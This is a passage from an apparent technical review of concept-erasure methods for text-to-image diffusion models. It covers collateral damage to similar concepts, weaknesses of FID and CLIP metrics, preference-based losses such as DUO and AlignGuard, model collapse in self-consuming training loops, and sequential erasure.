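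A single picture matters little, because the next one has a different background. Features that recur do the harm. Suppose a feature appears in a share r of the reference images and a share b of the images the model draws without a prompt. In a simple additive model, a reference image with the feature shifts the prediction towards it by 1 − b, and an image without it shifts the prediction away by b. The average shift is

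$$r(1-b) - (1-r)\,b = r - b$$

If trees appear in 60% of the church pictures and 15% of unprompted ones, the average push against trees is 0.45, nearly half the push against churches. A red door that is equally rare in both sets gets no push. A narrow prompt already leaves out some forms of the target, and it also tends to make the surroundings more uniform, which increases r.

Co-Erasing's refinement and Bi-Erasing's masks are meant to remove unrelated features before training. Erasing with text alone does not avoid the problem, because a model trained on captioned photographs of churches among trees probably associates the word "church" with trees too.

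### Guns, cameras and umbrellas

*Beyond Text Prompts* tests whether models can still generate objects similar to the erased target. After erasing guns, the researchers prompted each model for phones, cameras and umbrellas, which resemble guns in shape or in how people hold them. After erasing the tench, they prompted for other sea and freshwater animals. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the requested object was still recognisable.

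| Erased concept | Requested object | Unmodified | ESD | UCE | Co-Erasing | TICoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Phone | 97.96 | 79.59 | 93.88 | 53.06 | 95.91 |
| Gun | Camera | 92.54 | 68.25 | 87.30 | 39.68 | 92.06 |
| Gun | Umbrella | 96.30 | 92.59 | 94.44 | 55.56 | 96.30 |
| Tench | Dolphin | 100.00 | 94.54 | 90.91 | 87.27 | 98.18 |
| Tench | Whale | 97.78 | 75.56 | 75.56 | 60.00 | 95.45 |
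| Tench | Goldfish | 98.15 | 75.93 | 59.62 | 48.15 | 96.30 |

Co-Erasing did worst on all six objects. Most of the percentages are consistent with sets of 45 to 63 pictures, so its camera score is probably 25 out of 63. The sample is small, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

Images are only part of the cause. ESD uses no image condition and still lost 24 percentage points on cameras, while Co-Erasing, which adds images to ESD, lost 53. For umbrellas, ESD lost about 4 points and Co-Erasing lost 41, so the images seem to account for nearly all of that damage.

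The test does not establish that the images caused this damage through entanglement. Co-Erasing might instead have damaged the model more broadly. Testing objects unrelated to guns, such as mountains, or using reference images of guns on a blank background would help to separate the two explanations, but the published table includes neither control.

The researchers who proposed TICoE also designed this measure and chose the objects. One of the five example prompts for cameras in *Beyond Text Prompts* describes a portrait of a woman in designer clothes and doesn't mention a camera. TICoE's score also depends on its settings, ranging from 71.4% to 90.5% across other guidance strengths, numbers of images and similar choices. The researchers seem to have chosen the final settings partly by this score. But even 71.4% is far above Co-Erasing's result for cameras.

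Using more text can also harm similar objects. When the researchers gave every method the same bank of prompts about guns, preservation (apparently of cameras) fell from 68.25% to 60.32% for ESD, from 87.30% to 39.68% for UCE and from 39.68% to 30.16% for Co-Erasing. This result suggests that a longer list of words does damage that FID on everyday captions does not show. When FID was the only measure of damage, the longer list had looked like an easy alternative to images.

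### Why FID and CLIP scores miss the damage

After gun erasure, UCE and Co-Erasing had nearly the same FID on 10,000 everyday captions (35.56 and 35.94), although one produced recognisable cameras more than twice as often as the other. Co-Erasing's CLIP score (0.304) was slightly higher than ESD's (0.302).

CLIP score and FID both describe the whole set of pictures, and few everyday captions mention anything close to the target. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 captions mention a camera, and erasure ruins 30 of those pictures, lowering the CLIP score of each by 0.1. The average then falls by only 0.0003, which disappears when researchers round to three decimals. FID also dilutes the damage because it pools all 10,000 pictures.

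An average over many object classes can also hide damage to a few of them. Li and colleagues prompted a model for each class in CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 kinds of object, and a classifier recognised 92.78% of the pictures after Co-Erasing. AdvUnlearn, a method based on adversarial training, scored 91.72%. This is good evidence against general collapse, but if the classifier had stopped recognising half the pictures in five classes close to the target, the average would have fallen by only 2.5 points.

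### Damage from text-based erasure

The broadest evidence on this kind of damage comes from methods that don't use generated reference sets. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark with more than 100 concepts, in *Erasing More Than Intended?* They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated images of related concepts, using at least ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. The related concepts include animals that look alike, artists with similar styles, and things people often name together, such as the sun and moon. They used CLIP to classify the images.

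Receler adds small trainable layers that suppress the target, and MACE trains a separate adapter for each concept. The first column of numbers below shows how often CLIP still recognised the target in the tests with similar objects, so lower is better. In the other columns, higher is better.

| Method | Target (%) | Similar objects (%) | Similar artists (%) | Things named together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
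| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

UCE preserved other concepts best but also left the target recognisable most often. The other four methods lost about 20 points on similar objects. Erasing one member of a pair such as sun and moon or lock and key also harmed the other, even though the two do not look much alike, so associations in language probably matter as well as appearance.

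Recognition rates understate the harm, because related animals often had distorted bodies even when they were still recognisable. When the three methods tested were used to erase cats, an automatic score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 87.7 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people also compared pairs of pictures and generally preferred those from the unmodified model.

Amara and colleagues found that erasing a concept had little or no effect on unrelated concepts, such as hot air balloons when the target was cats. The damage is thus concentrated in concepts close to the target, which everyday captions rarely test.

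Which related concepts a model should still be able to generate after erasure is partly a policy decision. EraseBench treats "weapon" as a concept to preserve when the target is "gun", and the Venus de Milo when the target is nudity. A developer could reasonably want a model to refuse some pictures of weapons, or could accept that it can no longer generate a few statues in return for stronger erasure.

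Erasing many concepts at once does more damage to unrelated ones. When Li and colleagues used MACE to erase five kinds of object together, accuracy on other objects fell from 98.7% to 12.6%. Adding Co-Erasing's images raised it only to 13.3%. In *ActErase* (2026), erasing several concepts together almost stopped the model from producing human figures. The paper contrasts this with erasing nudity alone.

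Amara and colleagues tried to limit this damage when erasing cats by adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of concepts the training method should preserve. Images of the protected animals improved but still had flaws, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. The evidence is a series of example images with no success rates, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for its method, CARE. Compared with an earlier method, CARE erased Snoopy slightly better and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu less. When each method erased Snoopy and Mickey at once, CARE preserved the other characters better but erased Mickey less completely.

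### How TICoE tries to separate the target

TICoE's text condition blends prompts such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At every training step, it takes a random weighted average of their embeddings e_i:

$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

One step might blend the embeddings of three prompts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next might use almost only one of them. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, each blend lies between the original embeddings. This should keep its meaning close to that of the prompts, although a point between two valid embeddings may not match any real description.

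The small transformer on the image side trains along with the denoising network. It processes three versions of the noisy latent together, at 100%, 75% and 50% of the original width and height, so its output can combine fine detail with overall layout.

In the ablation for guns, the number of prompts and the image sizes affected resistance to attack, but with no consistent trend. The attack success rate was 26% with ten prompts, 12% with 20 and 22% with 50, compared with 2% for the chosen configuration. Using only the two larger image sizes gave 26%, and adding a fourth, smaller size gave 10%. Because these differences are so irregular, identifying the best number of prompts or sizes would require repeated runs.

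*Beyond Text Prompts* credits the multi-scale features with distinguishing the target from similar objects. However, the ablation table has no preservation scores. The loss also uses no pictures of cameras and has no term that rewards preserving them, so it is hard to see how the transformer would learn to do so.

A simpler explanation for the advantage over Co-Erasing is that TICoE uses pictures as input and only text as the condition. Both of the frozen network's predictions start from the same noisy picture. Any trees still visible through the noise affect both predictions, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels their effect and leaves mainly the effect of the word "church". In Co-Erasing, the picture enters only the conditional prediction, so the effect of its trees does not cancel.

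This does not explain why TICoE also preserves cameras better than ESD, which uses a text condition too. ESD's training inputs come from the model being changed, so they may start to show other handheld objects as guns disappear. The correction would then apply to pictures of things developers want to keep, whereas TICoE's fixed images continue to show guns. Running ESD on the same fixed images, with and without the transformer, would test this explanation.

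### Are generated references unbiased?

The generated images in *Beyond Text Prompts* may be biased, although the paper calls them "unbiased visual priors". As in Co-Erasing, each concept has one template, sometimes with added phrases that favour certain settings, and a classifier removes poor pictures. This filtering probably favours images in which the object is large and easy to recognise.

The phrases and filter make these images a biased sample of what the model draws for one prompt. Even an unbiased sample would entangle churches with trees, because the model tends to draw them together.

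Photographs also have recurring surroundings, so replacing generated images with photographs would not solve the problem. Before training, developers could instead run an object detector on the reference images and on a set of unprompted ones, and compare how often each object appears. A large difference would indicate likely damage to unrelated concepts.

### Matched pairs

Another remedy, which VisualErase also uses, is to train the model on two versions of the same scene, one with the target and one without. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nude woman in a forest. A model trained only to avoid this picture could also forget women and forests. Adding a picture of a clothed woman in the same forest helps because the difference between the two pictures identifies what to remove.

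Changing the prompt from "naked" to "dressed" often produced a different person or background. Park and colleagues therefore generated the nude picture first, added noise up to 75% of the way to pure noise, and had the model remove the noise with "dressed" as the prompt and negative guidance away from "naked". This technique, SDEdit, keeps the picture's rough layout. They made 256 pairs and used NudeNet to check that only the unsafe picture in each pair showed nudity.

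This much noise also changes details of the face and background. If these changes are random, they should mostly average out over many pairs, like the differing backgrounds in a reference set. Changes that recur in most pairs, such as a different pose, would still enter the training signal.

### The preference loss

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) treats each pair as a preference for the safe image x⁺ over the unsafe image x⁻. The starting point is a reward r for each image, which determines the probability of the preference:

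$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If training maximises the reward while penalising departures from the original model p_φ, the best new model p_θ satisfies

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\phi(x)} + \text{constant}$$

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. Substituting this into the first formula removes the reward, so nobody has to train a separate model to calculate it. A diffusion model cannot easily calculate p(x), but its denoising error ℓ(x) can take the place of −log p(x), up to scaling. The resulting loss for one pair is

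$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(x^+) - \ell_\phi(x^+)) - (\ell_\theta(x^-) - \ell_\phi(x^-))\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the original model has an error of 0.10 on both images. At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the error falls to 0.09 on the safe image and rises to 0.14 on the unsafe one, the bracket is −0.05. With β = 100, the loss falls to 0.007 and this pair has almost no further influence. Fuchi and Takagi's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the error grows.

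Features that the two images share contribute to both errors. Lowering one error and raising the other pulls the weights in opposite directions for those features, so their effects largely cancel.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so it can stay the same while the model gets worse at drawing both scenes. For example, if the errors rose from 0.09 and 0.14 to 0.12 and 0.17, the loss would not change. Park and colleagues add a second term that makes the new model's prediction for pure noise match the original's. Without this term, ordinary pictures became unrecognisable when β was small.

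### Results for DUO

DUO blocked nearly 90% of attacks on nudity, and its FID on everyday captions was 13.59 to 13.65, close to the original model's 13.52. About 64 image pairs were enough to achieve this. But under one attack that uses access to the model's weights, DUO produced completely corrupted images, which count as successful defences even though they don't show a safe version of the requested scene.

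Violence was harder to erase. Park and colleagues divided it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, and trained a separate adapter for each. To test the effect on similar-looking concepts, they generated images of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. They measured how far these differed from the original model's images with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is lower when images are more alike. In one of these tests, DUO, which uses image pairs, changed the images much less than ESD but more than SPM, another text-based method. DUO scored 0.18 or 0.28 depending on its strength, compared with 0.58 for ESD and 0.11 for SPM.

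LPIPS also does not measure whether the ketchup was still recognisable, so these results are not comparable with those for cameras. Park and colleagues acknowledge that DUO may affect concepts that closely resemble the target, and suggest including such concepts in the pairs.

### Pairs for hundreds of concepts

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, applies the same kind of loss to 723 harmful concepts in seven categories. A language model writes unsafe prompts for each concept and rewrites each one as a safe prompt, and the image model generates a picture from every prompt. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 of them for training. The method trains one adapter per category and then merges them.

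AlignGuard uses each pair twice, and training favours the safe picture both times. Training with the unsafe prompt teaches the model to ignore the harmful part of a request, while training with the safe prompt helps it keep following harmless requests. Without the safe-prompt training, the share of unsafe outputs on AlignGuard's own test prompts rose from 7% to 16%, and FID rose from 70.96 to 74.82.

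| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unsafe, own prompts (%) | Unsafe, 4,703 risky prompts (%) | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51 | 36 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| ESD, 7 category names | 22 | 25 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD, 723 concepts | 10 | 18 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| AlignGuard | 7 | 11 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Erasing all 723 concepts made ESD much safer but severely degraded its ordinary images. AlignGuard avoided this damage, although it also had far more training data than ESD, which received only words.

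The two images in an AlignGuard pair match less closely than those in a DUO pair. AlignGuard's instructions for rewriting prompts call for a "very positive statement", which may be the opposite of the original. If unsafe images tend to be dark and safe ones bright, training could also move the model away from dark images. For a similar reason, Park and colleagues had rejected pairs made by changing the prompt. AlignGuard's much larger and more varied set may average out many accidental differences, but not a consistent change of mood.

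The choice of safe picture affected both safety and ordinary image quality. When Liu and colleagues replaced the paired safe pictures with a black image, 21% of outputs were unsafe and FID rose to 85.38. When they used an unsafe picture with a warning sign over it, 16% were unsafe and FID was 70.01. The paired pictures produced fewer unsafe outputs than either alternative, but their FID was slightly worse than with the warning sign.

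Liu and colleagues point out that a knife that is harmless in a kitchen can be harmful in a scene of harassment. Yet they measured preservation only on everyday captions, which would reveal little about whether the model had stopped drawing kitchen knives. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) continues research on preference-based erasure in models that need only a few sampling steps.

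A useful next experiment would erase guns using pairs of pictures in which a person holds a gun in one and a camera or phone in the other. This would follow Park and colleagues' suggestion and include the related objects most at risk of damage in the training signal. Scoring images of umbrellas, which would not appear in the pairs, would show whether the protection extends to other objects. An attack test would show whether guns return, as cats did when Amara and colleagues protected too many related concepts.

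## Does a model drift when it is trained on its own images?

Co-Erasing, TICoE and DUO generate their reference images before erasure begins, and a frozen copy of the original model stays available throughout training. Any damage from training affects neither the images nor the copy.

In a self-consuming loop, each round of training uses images that the previous round's model produced, so flaws in one round's output become training examples for the next. Studies of such loops have found that the models deteriorate severely, which is often called model collapse. These results are relevant when developers erase one concept after another, starting each round from the model the last round produced, but they do not apply directly to a single round of erasure.

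### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

The simplest loop describes each image by one number, such as its brightness. In round t, the model is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ_t and variance σ_t². Each round draws n samples from it and fits the next distribution to them by maximum likelihood:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu_{t+1})^2$$

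The fitted mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the samples, so the samples lie slightly closer to it than to the true mean. This makes the fitted variance a little too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{T}^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{T}\sigma_0^2$$

With 200 samples, the size of Co-Erasing's image set, the expected variance falls by 0.5% per round, and about 61% remains after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each sample average differs from the true mean by a random amount. After 100 rounds, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point equals the variance lost, about 39% of the original.

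A few unusually wide runs pull the average up to 61%. In a typical run, only about 37% of the variance remains. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in each round, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 60% because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the starting variance.

Adding real data to every round stops the decline in variance. If 10% of the samples in each round are fresh draws from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 97% of its starting value. The real samples restore more variance the further the model has drifted, while the amount lost to sampling does not grow.

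Keeping all earlier samples also works. Round k then fits the distribution to kn samples, and the expected loss shrinks quickly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_T^2] = \sigma_0^2\prod_{k=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{nk^2}\right)$$

For n = 200, more than 99% of the variance remains however many rounds follow, but the dataset grows every time.

One round of training a model on its own images removes only 0.5% of the variance, which is negligible compared with the gaps that a narrow prompt and strong guidance leave in a set of reference images.

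### Repeated training on generated images

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that the quality or variety of a model's output falls from one round of training to the next unless each round includes enough fresh real data. They named this decline Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease.

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, tested a loop closer to what users of Stable Diffusion do. They fine-tuned version 1.5 on a small dataset, generated one image for each caption, and fine-tuned the original model again on those images. They repeated this for six rounds with Pokémon drawings, handwriting, butterflies and celebrity faces. Because every round restarted from the original weights, damage could pass from one round to the next only through the images.

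Image quality began to fall in the third round, and the pictures became unrecognisable two or three rounds later. The researchers varied eleven other factors, including the learning rate, the captions and the number of images, but FID still rose to about double or more over the six rounds. It doubled even when 90% of the training images in every round were real. Keeping all earlier images did not prevent the decline.

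The guidance scale affected the drift most. At a scale of 1, the images grew blurrier until they lost all structure. At the usual 7.5, colours became saturated and repetitive patterns appeared. The images degraded most slowly at 2.5 for drawings and handwriting and at 1.5 for photographs. Images that look best to a viewer can therefore be poor training data for the next round.

Yoon and colleagues explain this with a model from genetics. If breeders keep only the tallest plants in each generation, average height rises steadily while the spread in height levels off. Guidance similarly favours some images over others in every round. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations per round would add up to 1.8 standard deviations after six rounds, even if the images remained as varied as before. The amount of fine detail in the generated images followed this pattern closely.

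The explanation does not fully account for the result with 90% real images. With that mix, if each round added the same shift, the total shift would level off at 1.11 times the first round's, which is too little to double FID. Overfitting may also contribute, since the model was trained for 100 passes through a small dataset in each round.

A loop can also lose variety in a way that variance barely registers. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), Shi, Wu and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch in every round, using only the previous model's output. They began with up to 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images. After each round, they measured how far the generated images G were from their nearest neighbours in the training set D:

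$$\mathrm{GS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G}\;\min_{z \in D}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,z)$$

The score is high when the model creates new images and near zero when it copies. It fell almost exponentially from round to round, and faster for smaller datasets. With 1,024 photographs, the model was already copying in the first round.

The cause appears to be clustering. If 1,000 points spread evenly over a square are regrouped into 20 tight clusters across that square, their variance hardly changes, but most points now have a very close neighbour. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set from nearest-neighbour distances. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the score above, much stronger than that of variance.

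Researchers tried to slow the decline by choosing training images that differed widely from one another. When they chose from the real photographs and all earlier output, FID after eight rounds was 44.7 instead of 75.7. For faces, 65% of the chosen images were real photographs, compared with 12.5% under random selection. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recovering real data, which developers could have kept separate from the generated images. Latent-space filtering also selects which images enter the next round.

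Loops can also run through several models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks in which generators train on one another's images. They measured diversity D as the variance between the models' average outputs. For networks with symmetric connections, they derived the bound

$$D_{\text{out}} \le \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

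Here D_data is the corresponding variance between the models' real datasets, λ is the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, and μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. For example, if four models each train on half real data and half synthetic data drawn equally from all four, then λ and μ₂ are both 1, and the variance between the models is at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. The bound assumes that training has settled and that every model matches the average features of its training mixture.

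In experiments with four generators on CIFAR-10, a larger share of synthetic data led to higher FID in every network tested, and denser connections between the models generally made them more alike. Training on another model's images is therefore no substitute for training on real data. In the theory, an instability can grow only if influence returns to the model where it started. VisualErase trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures edited by version 1.5, but version 1.4 doesn't influence version 1.5, so the two don't form a loop.

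Nearly all of these experiments train a model to reproduce its own images, whereas an erasure method trains it to avoid some of them. SIMS and Neon use the deterioration by steering away from a model trained on its own output.

### Generated images as a stand-in for lost training data

Erasure also requires examples of what a model should keep, but developers often no longer have the original training data. Generative replay, a method from continual learning (the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old abilities), provides a substitute. Before an update, the model generates examples of what it has already learned, and developers include them in the training data.

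*Selective Amnesia*, by Heng and Soh (2023), brought this idea to concept erasure. It trains the model on generated images of the content to keep and also penalises changes to the weights that matter most for that content. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes it as the first work to treat forgetting a concept as a continual-learning problem.

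A network that learns to reproduce replay images also learns their flaws, as with Custom Diffusion's oversaturated dogs. Training the network to match a frozen copy of its original self avoids this. The two networks start out identical, so the initial loss is zero for every image, however flawed. This kind of replay therefore cannot cause drift by itself. It only resists changes that the erasure causes, and only for content similar to the replayed images.

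Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, use matching to protect FLUX.1 [dev], which has 12 billion parameters. FLUX predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction between noise and image, instead of the noise itself. To erase nudity, the researchers generate 6 to 10 images from one prompt, such as "a nude girl", with a fixed random seed. They then train a small adapter whose predictions for the harmless part of the prompt, "girl", have to match those of the unchanged model:

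$$L_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_{\theta_0}(x_t, c_{\text{keep}}) - v_{\theta}(x_t, c_{\text{keep}}) \rVert^2$$

A few images from one prompt cover very little, and the researchers found that this loss alone did not protect artistic styles or complex relationships that the prompt left out. They added a second loss based on the network's attention to unrelated words that a language model selects.

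The method also adjusts the weight λ of the preservation losses during training:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda_t - \beta\left[\frac{L_p(\theta_t) - L_p(\theta_{t+1})}{\alpha} + \varepsilon\right]\right)$$

L_p is the total preservation loss, α the learning rate, β the speed of adjustment and ε the tolerated damage. The paper uses α = 0.001 and β = 0.1. If ε is 0.5 and the preservation loss rises by 0.001 in one step, the bracket equals −0.5 and λ increases by 0.05. Preservation therefore gets more weight when the damage exceeds the tolerance.

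On the 4,703 risky prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 605 to 182, while FID on everyday captions rose only from 21.32 to 21.67. UCE had slightly fewer detections (173) but a higher FID (30.71). The methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate what the generated images contributed. Robustness remained poor, and the attack from *To Generate or Not* succeeded 68.8% of the time.

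The paper also extends the method to video and reports a "concept drift rate", the share of initially clean videos in which the erased concept appears in a later frame. This rate does not measure drift from repeated training. For one set of nudity prompts, it was 7.2%, compared with 23.6% for a version that did not extend the erasure across frames.

### A teacher that changes during training

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use no fixed copy of the original. Their method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), trains a student network with weights θ and keeps a teacher with weights θ*, which follows the student slowly. As in ESD, each update uses a partly denoised image of the target concept, but here the teacher generates it. The student then learns to make the same prediction for this unfinished image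 with the concept's name as with an empty prompt:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)] \rVert^2, \qquad \theta^* \leftarrow m\,\theta^* + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The sg operation treats the prediction with the empty prompt as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. After each update, the teacher, which becomes the finished model, moves a small step towards the student. If m is 0.999 and the student does not change, the teacher takes about 690 updates to cover half the distance.

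SDD therefore forms a small loop within one training run. The images come from the changing teacher, the targets come from the changing student, and no term in the loss keeps either network close to the original. The student removed the target concept early, but its images deteriorated easily. When prompted for sunflowers by Van Gogh, the student began producing realistic photographs, while the averaged teacher kept producing paintings of sunflowers without his style. Averaging filters out some of the student's short-lived errors, but a persistent error would eventually reach the teacher.

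The measured damage was modest. The CLIP score fell from 0.277 to 0.267. FID against real photographs improved from 21.3 to 15.4, but it also improved for every other method with a reported score, so it is weak evidence about drift here. The share of images containing nudity fell from 74.18% to 1.68% on 5,000 images from prompts that combined the name of a country with "body", compared with 14.32% for the stronger of two ESD versions.

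SDD can also erase several concepts in one run. It generates each image from one concept chosen at random and gives the student a single prompt that joins the names of all the concepts. Erasing 20 harmful concepts cut the share of inappropriate images on risky prompts from 24.4% to 5.0%. Nudity in the "body" test fell less than before, to 12.6%.

### Erasing one concept after another

Requests for erasure rarely arrive together (an artist may object one month and a celebrity the next), so developers may apply each erasure to the model that the last one produced. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* with sequences of 12 artistic styles or 12 objects. They used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object with more than 98% accuracy. One of their two erasure methods was Concept Ablation,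 which redirects each target to a harmless substitute, called an anchor.

After a few erasures, the model began to lose styles and objects that nobody had asked to remove, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful pictures. When the researchers returned to the original model and erased all the concepts together, it kept far more of its abilities, but each new request then meant repeating all the earlier erasures.

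The distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀ grew sharply in sequential erasure and stayed nearly constant in joint erasure. The number of updates did not explain this, because the gap remained when both procedures had made 2,100 updates for six concepts. Lee and colleagues connect distance to damage through a bound on the change in the loss L for retained concepts:

$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta_0)| \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

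H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. The bound limits the damage when the weights stay close to the original, but it does not imply that a large move must be harmful. Direction also matters, because 12 erasures that each move the weights by one unit produce a total move of about 3.5 units if their directions are unrelated and 12 units if they are the same. Lee and colleagues found that erasures with the same anchor produced very similar weight changes, which may help explain the accumulation in methods that reuse an anchor.

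Their remedies need no generated images. One is to erase each concept separately from the original model and merge the results, which preserved the most overall among their general-purpose remedies. Another protects concepts close to the target by removing part of the training gradient g:

$$g' = (I - P)\,g$$

P projects onto the space spanned by the text embeddings of related concepts. The gradient that remains after removing this projection is perpendicular to those embeddings, so an update along it does not change how the cross-attention layers process those concepts.

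George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, do rely on generated images. Their method, LACU, uses the model from the previous erasure as its teacher. The teacher generates images of the next target, such as an apple on a cutting board, and the student learns to treat the prompt as if it asked for "a sliced red fruit" on the board. LACU chooses this replacement from ten candidates by comparing the teacher's predictions for two prompts a and b on the same K noisy latents:

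$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \epsilon(z_k, a) - \epsilon(z_k, b)\rVert^2$$

A small distance means the erasure requires only a small change. The same measure identifies the ten related concepts most at risk. The teacher generates images of these concepts and of some unrelated content, and the student has to match the teacher's predictions on those images. A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to the teacher's.

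George and colleagues erased ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt and apples. They used a vision-language model to judge the images and averaged the results over five random orders of erasure. The table shows the percentage of tests passed, so higher is better. DUGE is an earlier method for sequential erasure.

| Method | Targets erased, after 10 (%) | Related concepts kept, after 1 / after 10 (%) | Unrelated concepts kept, after 1 / after 10 (%) |
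|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 96 | 55 / 9 | 77 / 8 |
| UCE | 96 | 65 / 8 | 39 / 5 |
| MACE | 97 | 69 / 3 | 83 / 2 |
| Concept Ablation | 90 | 73 / 34 | 84 / 34 |
| DUGE | 74 | 70 / 62 | 85 / 73 |
| LACU | 90 | 84 / 72 | 89 / 87 |

The high erasure scores in the first three rows mean little, because a model that can hardly draw anything also fails to draw the erased concepts. UCE collapses even though it uses no images, so repeated changes to the weights are enough on their own to cause collapse.

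In LACU, images generated by an already altered model reduced the damage to related concepts. After ten erasures in one experiment, the full method kept 74% of related concepts, compared with 39% without these images and 61% without the penalty on weight changes.

The decline has not stopped, however. In the table, the score for related concepts fell from 84% to 72% over nine further erasures, losing about 1.7% of its remaining value each time. At that rate, it would be about 15% after 100 erasures. The rate may change, but George and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed model could face hundreds or thousands of erasure requests.

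The LACU paper does not test the method with the original model as the teacher for replay. Using the original would prevent errors from passing from one teacher to the next, but it could bring back erased content. For example, if an earlier round erased apples, the original may still add them to a bowl of peaches, and training on that image would preserve them. The model from the previous round is less likely to add apples, but it has accumulated damage from earlier rounds. A developer could instead use images from the original and discard any that contain an erased concept, if a classifier can reliably recognise those concepts.

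### Which procedures form a loop

Whether flaws can feed back depends on which model generates the images and which one sets the training targets.

| Procedure | Images come from | Targets come from | Self-consuming loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Erasing, TICoE, EraseAnything++ | Original model | Frozen original | No |
| DUO | Original model | The image pairs, with the frozen original as reference | No |
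| ESD | Model being trained | Frozen original | Partly: only the images change |
| SDD | Slowly averaged teacher | Model being trained | Yes, within one run |
| LACU | Model from the previous erasure | The same model | Yes, from one erasure to the next |

Any method in the first two rows would become part of a loop if developers reapplied it with the erased model as the new original. They can avoid this by storing the true original and training a separate adapter from it for each concept. EraseAnything++ combines adapters trained this way. However, Lee and colleagues found that many concepts disappear abruptly once a weight change passes a certain strength. Averaging many adapters could leave some changes below that strength, so the concepts they target might not be erased.

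Adding an erased model's failures to the reference set and training again does not have to create a full loop either. The new images come from the changed model, but a frozen copy of the original can still provide the targets, and training moves the model away from those images.

### When erased content returns

Later training can also undo an earlier erasure. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues studied this for erasing individual training images, a narrower task than erasing a concept. They removed 300 celebrity photographs, one at a time, from a model that generates faces. A photograph counted as forgotten if the model's attempt to reproduce it scored below 0.7 on a copy-detection measure.

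Among photographs that passed this test immediately after deletion, 3.1% to 53.9% failed it at the end of the sequence, depending on the method. The later deletions did not reuse those photographs. One method that trains on generated, edited versions of the photographs had a failure rate of 52.3%, so generated substitutes do not guarantee lasting removal. The ranking of methods is uncertain because one method's failure rate ranged from 7% to 41% across three sets of 200 photographs.

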